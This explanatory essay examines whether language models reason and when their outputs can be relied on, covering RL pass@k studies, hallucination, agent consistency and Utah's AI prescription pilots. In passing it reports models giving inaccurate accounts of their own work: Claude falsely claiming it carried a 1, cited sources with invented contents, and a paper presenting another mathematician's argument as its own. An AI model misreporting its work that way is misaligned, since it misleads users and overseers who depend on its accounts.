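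Discarding failed steps can make a long proof much more likely to be right. If a proof has 100 steps and each recalled step is right 95% of the time, all 100 will be right only 0.6% of the time. If a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries every step the check rejects, the whole proof will be right 59% of the time.

It therefore matters what does the checking. Kambhampati points out that ordinary software often guides models and verifies their output, as Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the unit distance model had used such help, he dismissed the idea and said, "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". OpenAI also says it had not set the model up to search through proof strategies.

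If so, the model must have produced very few bad steps or rejected most of them itself. In either case, something in the network had to be sensitive to whether a step was valid for these particular number systems, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Kambhampati could answer that a model may learn what good and bad steps look like without following the logic of either. That is possible, but a proof this long would come out right only if a step's appearance were a very reliable sign of its validity.

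The use of known tools in a new proof doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because mathematicians who reason also use known tools. A better test would use a newly invented mathematical structure with its own axioms. If models retrieve steps, they should do much worse on it than on a familiar structure whose theorems are equally hard to prove. If they work from the definitions, the gap should be much smaller. Researchers could write matched pairs of theorems, much as McCoy and colleagues paired Pig Latin with Boar Etruscan, and use Lean to check the proofs.

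The mistakes would also be informative. A model that retrieves steps should often apply a theorem to a case that resembles the usual ones but lacks a condition the theorem requires. The famous problems of 2026 provide little evidence of this kind, because they belong to fields with huge literatures and the companies mostly publish successful attempts.

The approximate retrieval hypothesis is also testable only if there is a limit to what counts as "approximate". If the word includes changing a remembered step until it fits a new problem, then no proof could count against the hypothesis, and the disagreement would be about which word to use. Bubeck thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than qualifying it with how they do it. He is right about theorems that Lean has checked. But the two accounts lead to different expectations about unfamiliar problems, and we can't tell from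 a list of successes which expectation is correct.

### Can rewards teach something new?

Reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation because it can reward steps that no person wrote. Typically, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The weakness of this method is that a model has to succeed before training can reinforce anything. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts in each batch, only about one batch in 600 will contain a success. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using the ones it got from pretraining.

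Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After the training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

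| Attempts (*k*) | pass@k of the base model | pass@k after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

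Lucky guesses may explain part of the result. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another model judged its written reasoning correct too. The trained model then kept its lead even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain all of the result, because Yue's group read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid ones.

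Very large values of *k* also pose a problem. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any model would write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis given unlimited attempts, as would a program that picked tokens at random. If a base model needs a billion attempts to find a proof and a trained one needs ten, it makes little sense to say that training added nothing.

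Longer training can produce clearer gains. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model got wrong on every attempt. On some mathematics tests, however, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that rewards can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model a set of invented rules for altering text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying two rules in a row. The model also improved on problems with longer chains of rules. Imitation training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect. If this holds for large models, Kambhampati may be right that new proofs consist of learned steps, but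 the ability to combine those steps would not have come from imitation.

These experiments used fairly small models. People outside the companies cannot run the base models behind the 2026 proofs, so they cannot say how often one of these models would have found the unit distance proof without reinforcement learning.

### Work that only people can judge

A proof either passes the Lean proof checker or fails, but most work has no such test. If training has taught models to reason well in general, their success in mathematics should carry over to work that people have to judge, but less of it should carry over if training has mainly taught them what passes a check.

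Even in mathematics, models have trouble with parts of the work that a checker doesn't test. Claude wrote an explanation of the Riemann proof that exceeded 250,000 pages. Alpöge found that its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. An intermediate step in OpenAI's November paper on matrices gave a new lower bound for a problem about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians had to point this out, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*.

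The August results had a similar problem with credit. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his work, since the paper presented his argument as its own. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed this, because attribution doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. People share the blame with the model, since they prepared the manuscripts with its help, and OpenAI's press release wrongly claimed that there had been no progress on the problems for a decade.

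Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

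On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness may help explain the others. A model that can't tell good work from bad can't discard its failures, and in the example of the 100-step proof, discarding failures raised the chance of success from 0.6% to 59%.

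Epoch's standard is demanding, and its employees have the advantage of knowing the organization's earlier projects and what its readers want. The tasks also come from a single organization. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores suggests that the benchmarks don't measure something that matters in this kind of work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgment by itself. Models had to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

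With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure shows that experts often disagree about such proposals too, which limits how well any model could do. A brilliant mathematician might also be a poor judge of safety research, so a model that scores low here could still really reason about mathematics. But by November, newer models had become far better at proofs without scoring higher on TASTE.

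## When can one rely on a system whose reasoning cannot be checked?

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its parameters, and few of their questions have answers that the proof assistant Lean could check. They still have to decide whether to act on what the model writes. They might act on it because the model has a good record on similar questions, because someone has checked this particular answer, or because someone understands the model well enough to predict that it will be right.

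People rely on something because it has a good record, because they can check the case at hand, or because they understand how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years on the strength of its record, before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A shopkeeper holds a banknote up to the light to check that it is real. Engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has crossed it because they can calculate the load it will bear. Researchers can explain only small parts of what happens inside a language model, so nobody can do a similar calculation for one. Users therefore depend mostly on the model's record and on checks of its individual outputs.

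### Records without explanations

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. On this view, a good record is enough to justify relying on a system. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people implicitly take this view of machine learning. AlphaFold 2 is the best case for reliabilism. Beisbart reports that the system has predicted over 200 million protein structures, and that a large share have proved very accurate when compared with measurements. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold relies on complex statistical associations that nobody can identify but that seem to work.

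Durán (2025) defends a version called computational reliabilism. He considers a group of researchers who found the drug baricitinib with help from a system belonging to the company BenevolentAI, and asks what justified them in believing it was a medically valid choice. He appeals to signs of reliability, including formal methods, the competence of the experts involved, and measured performance. This justification does not require anyone to see inside the algorithm.

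This seems right for AlphaFold, but it has advantages that a language model lacks. It always receives the same kind of input and does the same job, and biologists can compare its predictions with structures they have measured. A language model's reliability can vary greatly from one kind of question to another. On LongFact, a test about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made unsupported claims only about 1% of the time, even without searching the web. On *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which asks about court cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, GPT-5.2 with web search made unsupported claims about 30% of the time.

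Part of that gap comes from stricter marking. LongFact's usual method checks claims against short extracts from search results, whereas Fan and colleagues check the cited source itself and count a claim as unsupported if the source doesn't back it up. But the questions were also harder. A user who trusted the model because of its 1% error rate would have been badly misled.

### What an error-free run proves

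How large does a record have to be? Suppose a system makes an error on each case with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The probability of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 error-free cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. The true rate could be much lower, but a system with a higher rate would get through 100 cases without an error less than 5% of the time.

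Utah is now building a record of this kind for Nolla Health's AI, which writes initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, on a daily basis. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

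If reviewers find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it falls to about 0.6%. Each error reviewers find raises the bound.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 100 patients | Upper bound after 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1.8% |

The system is unlikely to get through 100 patients without an error if every disagreement with a clinician counts as one. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients is below 2%. But two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same patient without either being wrong, so the error rate will depend on which disagreements reviewers count as errors.

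The bounds also cover only errors that reviewers notice. For example, a physician who reads the file the next day won't see a rash that appears three weeks later. If reviewers notice half of the errors, the bound after 500 patients is 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

A system can have a low average error rate and still fail every patient in a small group. Suppose that one patient in 200 has a condition that makes the usual treatment unsuitable, and that the system never takes it into account. The overall error rate would be only 0.5%, even though the system would be wrong for every patient with the condition. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include nobody with the condition, and an 8% chance that the first 500 include nobody with it.

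Weekly samples are slow to reveal a new fault. If the system issued 100 prescriptions a week and a physician reviewed ten of them, a fault that affected 1% of patients would take about ten weeks, on average, to appear in the sample. More review would cost more, and the service's starting price of $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*) would not pay for much of a physician's time.

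The record is stronger evidence because Nolla's system has a narrow use. It treats only adults, offers no oral drugs, does not cover severe acne and can choose only from treatments the company has approved. These restrictions keep new patients similar to earlier ones. They also limit the harm from a wrong choice, and anyone can understand them without knowing how the model chooses.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, starts a separate record for each drug class. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a class has no errors in its first 250, the bound on its error rate is 1.2%. The Utah Office of AI Policy can adjust how a rule applies to a specific AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the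 company replaces the underlying model, it also needs a new record, even if the product keeps its name, because the old record is evidence about a different system.

No feasible record is long enough to show that a disaster is very rare. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers therefore also analyze how parts can fail, which requires an understanding that researchers lack for language models.

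A record also can't determine what error rate is acceptable or who should bear the consequences of the errors. Even if the error rate is below 1%, a patient harmed by a prescription is owed more than that statistic. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that when using a model needs moral justification, reliability is insufficient and people must also have sound procedures for handling its outputs. Utah's staged reviews are one such procedure.

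### The same task, five times

A record is also less informative if the system behaves differently when given the same case again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested for this in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a database. They ran 15 models five times on each task. One set of 165 tasks required browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other set had 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. It originally had 50, but 24 were dropped because an earlier study had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys.

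Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. They measured consistency as

consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The next table compares two imaginary agents that are both right 80% of the time.

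| | Solves the same 80% of tasks every time | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Succeeds in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A company could work well with the first agent by finding out which tasks it can't do and giving those to people. The second might fail at any task. But a mathematician who can check each attempt is better off with the second agent, because it almost always succeeds eventually.

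Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases, up to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the others. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways. Most models handled tool errors well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

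These results come from two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and the study predates the strongest models of late 2026. Some of the inconsistency in practice may also come from vague instructions, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats as a separate possible cause, along with differences in how an agent plans the same task from one run to the next.

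Organizations can test an agent's reliability before they deploy it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more of them where results vary or mistakes matter more. It also recommends that the organization set minimum scores beforehand, so that it can't look at the results and choose minimums its agent happens to meet. The scores are kept separate because a high average could hide a tendency to break rules.

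An individual user can also test a system easily by repeating a question. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but they may all be wrong even if they agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1.

### Popular mistakes and invented facts

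Models trained to imitate human text tend to repeat popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin and colleagues released in 2021, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of such misconceptions. One example is what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot, which many people would wrongly say is arthritis. The larger models of the time tended to do worse, presumably because they were better at predicting what people write. Later training has reduced such errors, but those that remain are hard to catch because a reviewer who shares the misconception will approve the answer.

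A more common problem today is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something plausible but false. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if the training text contained none. They start from the problem of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true statements from the training text and half random errors. One can use a language model to sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also make errors when it writes. Leaving out some small correction terms,

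share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

A model can learn to sort correctly spelled words from misspelled ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can't recognize a wrong date for a person whose birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. For a similar reason, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

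A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know, and later training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues think models do this too rarely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

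Grading is probably not the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also points to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It cites a proof that no language model can give the correct answer to every possible input, even when those answers are computable. The proof does not establish how often models will be wrong on the questions people ask, and a model could avoid inventing facts by always saying "I don't know".

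### Teaching models to decline

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it should decline. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

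Models now differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on more than 40 topics, without web search. When it introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to its *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it therefore answers more than half wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. For two of Google's Gemini 4 models, that share is only 4%.

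That figure can't be the only basis for choosing a model, since a model that declines nearly every question will do well on it. The next best result, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Fable has the highest net score because it answers more questions correctly and the net score subtracts only one point for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, Fable would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29 per hundred questions, which is worse than declining all of them. This comparison is a little unfair, since Fable might have declined more often if told about the larger penalty, but people who ask about drug doses usually don't mention a penalty.

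Declining to answer helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model may not be able to do this. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence could be perfectly calibrated, but its user would not know which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. They were also better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on more open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models had become worse at this.

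### Checking each answer

A user who can check every answer doesn't need to know how often the model is right, or why. The proof checker Lean comes closest to making this possible. It can check a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read, though people must still check that the much shorter formal statement of the theorem means what they intended. A person or model must also write the whole argument in a formal language, and few arguments outside mathematics and software can take that form.

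Running a program takes less work but proves less, because it shows only that the program works on the inputs tried. Such tests are another kind of record, so if a program handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without an error, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its error rate for similar invoices. Tests also can't reveal that the request itself makes no sense. A calculator returns −3 for twelve eggs minus fifteen, and o4-mini's answers seldom pointed out the problem with questions like this either.

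The usual way to check a claim about the world is to look at its source. Fan and colleagues had models cite a source for each factual claim, and found that the models often cited a real document but invented part of what it said. Confirming that the document exists will not catch this error. Two graduate students needed about ten hours to check about 120 claims about research papers, or five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. If a lawyer has to spend that long on every claim in a long memo, the model may not save her much time.

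A second model can do this checking much more cheaply. Fan and colleagues used one, which they call a judge, to mark the answers in their test. The searches for ten answers, which contained roughly 120 claims, cost about 11 cents, not counting the cost of running the judge. On whether the source supported a claim, the judge agreed with the two students' shared verdict 87.9% of the time, while the students had agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

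Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and a judge correctly classifies 88% of each kind. The judge would pass about 62 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, and would wrongly reject about 8 supported ones. About 5.5% of the claims that passed would be unsupported, down from 30% of the original claims. This would be a large improvement for a student looking for background reading, but probably not good enough for a court filing, where a single invented precedent can do serious damage.

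The calculation also assumes that the judge is no more likely to err on claims the first model got wrong than on other claims. Models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement could be smaller. A judge that reads the source has some protection against this, and much more than a judge that reads only the answer, because it has evidence the first model may have lacked.

For much professional work, such as the Epoch AI tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), no source or test can settle whether the result is good. Where only an expert can check the result, the expert's time limits how much work one can safely give to a model. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish an assistant, whose output a person approves before it takes effect, from an agent that acts alone. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest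 may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an agent.

### Models simple enough to read

The remaining option is to use a system that people can understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

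She also objected to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model always matched the black box, one could use it instead. Otherwise, it will sometimes be wrong, and a user can't tell when. Written explanations from language models have the same weakness, as when Claude wrongly said it had carried a 1 while adding 36 and 59.

A readable model lets people catch errors in their own cases, which a good track record can't do. A defendant can look at the model's list, see that the court has counted four offenses instead of three, and have the mistake corrected. If the formula were secret, she might never learn that the number of offenses mattered.

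Critics reply that insisting on readable models can mean giving up knowledge. *The Epistemology of Machine Learning* (2022) argues that machines can discover things beyond human experience and reason, and that calls for interpretability may therefore be misplaced. AlphaFold supports this reply because it predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody knows a short list of rules that can do the same. A biologist who waited for such a list before using AlphaFold's predictions would lose a great deal, and she can test the most important predictions in a laboratory.

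Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit in a table with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of offenses. Ordinary text has no such columns, and no one could write a short list of rules for reading a contract. But one can often split a job so that a language model does only the reading. For a benefits claim, the model could fill in a form with the applicant's income, rent and number of children, and quote the sentence in her letter that each entry comes from. Published rules would then determine the payment. The model could still misread the letter, but a clerk or the applicant could check the few entries against the quoted sentences in a minute or two.
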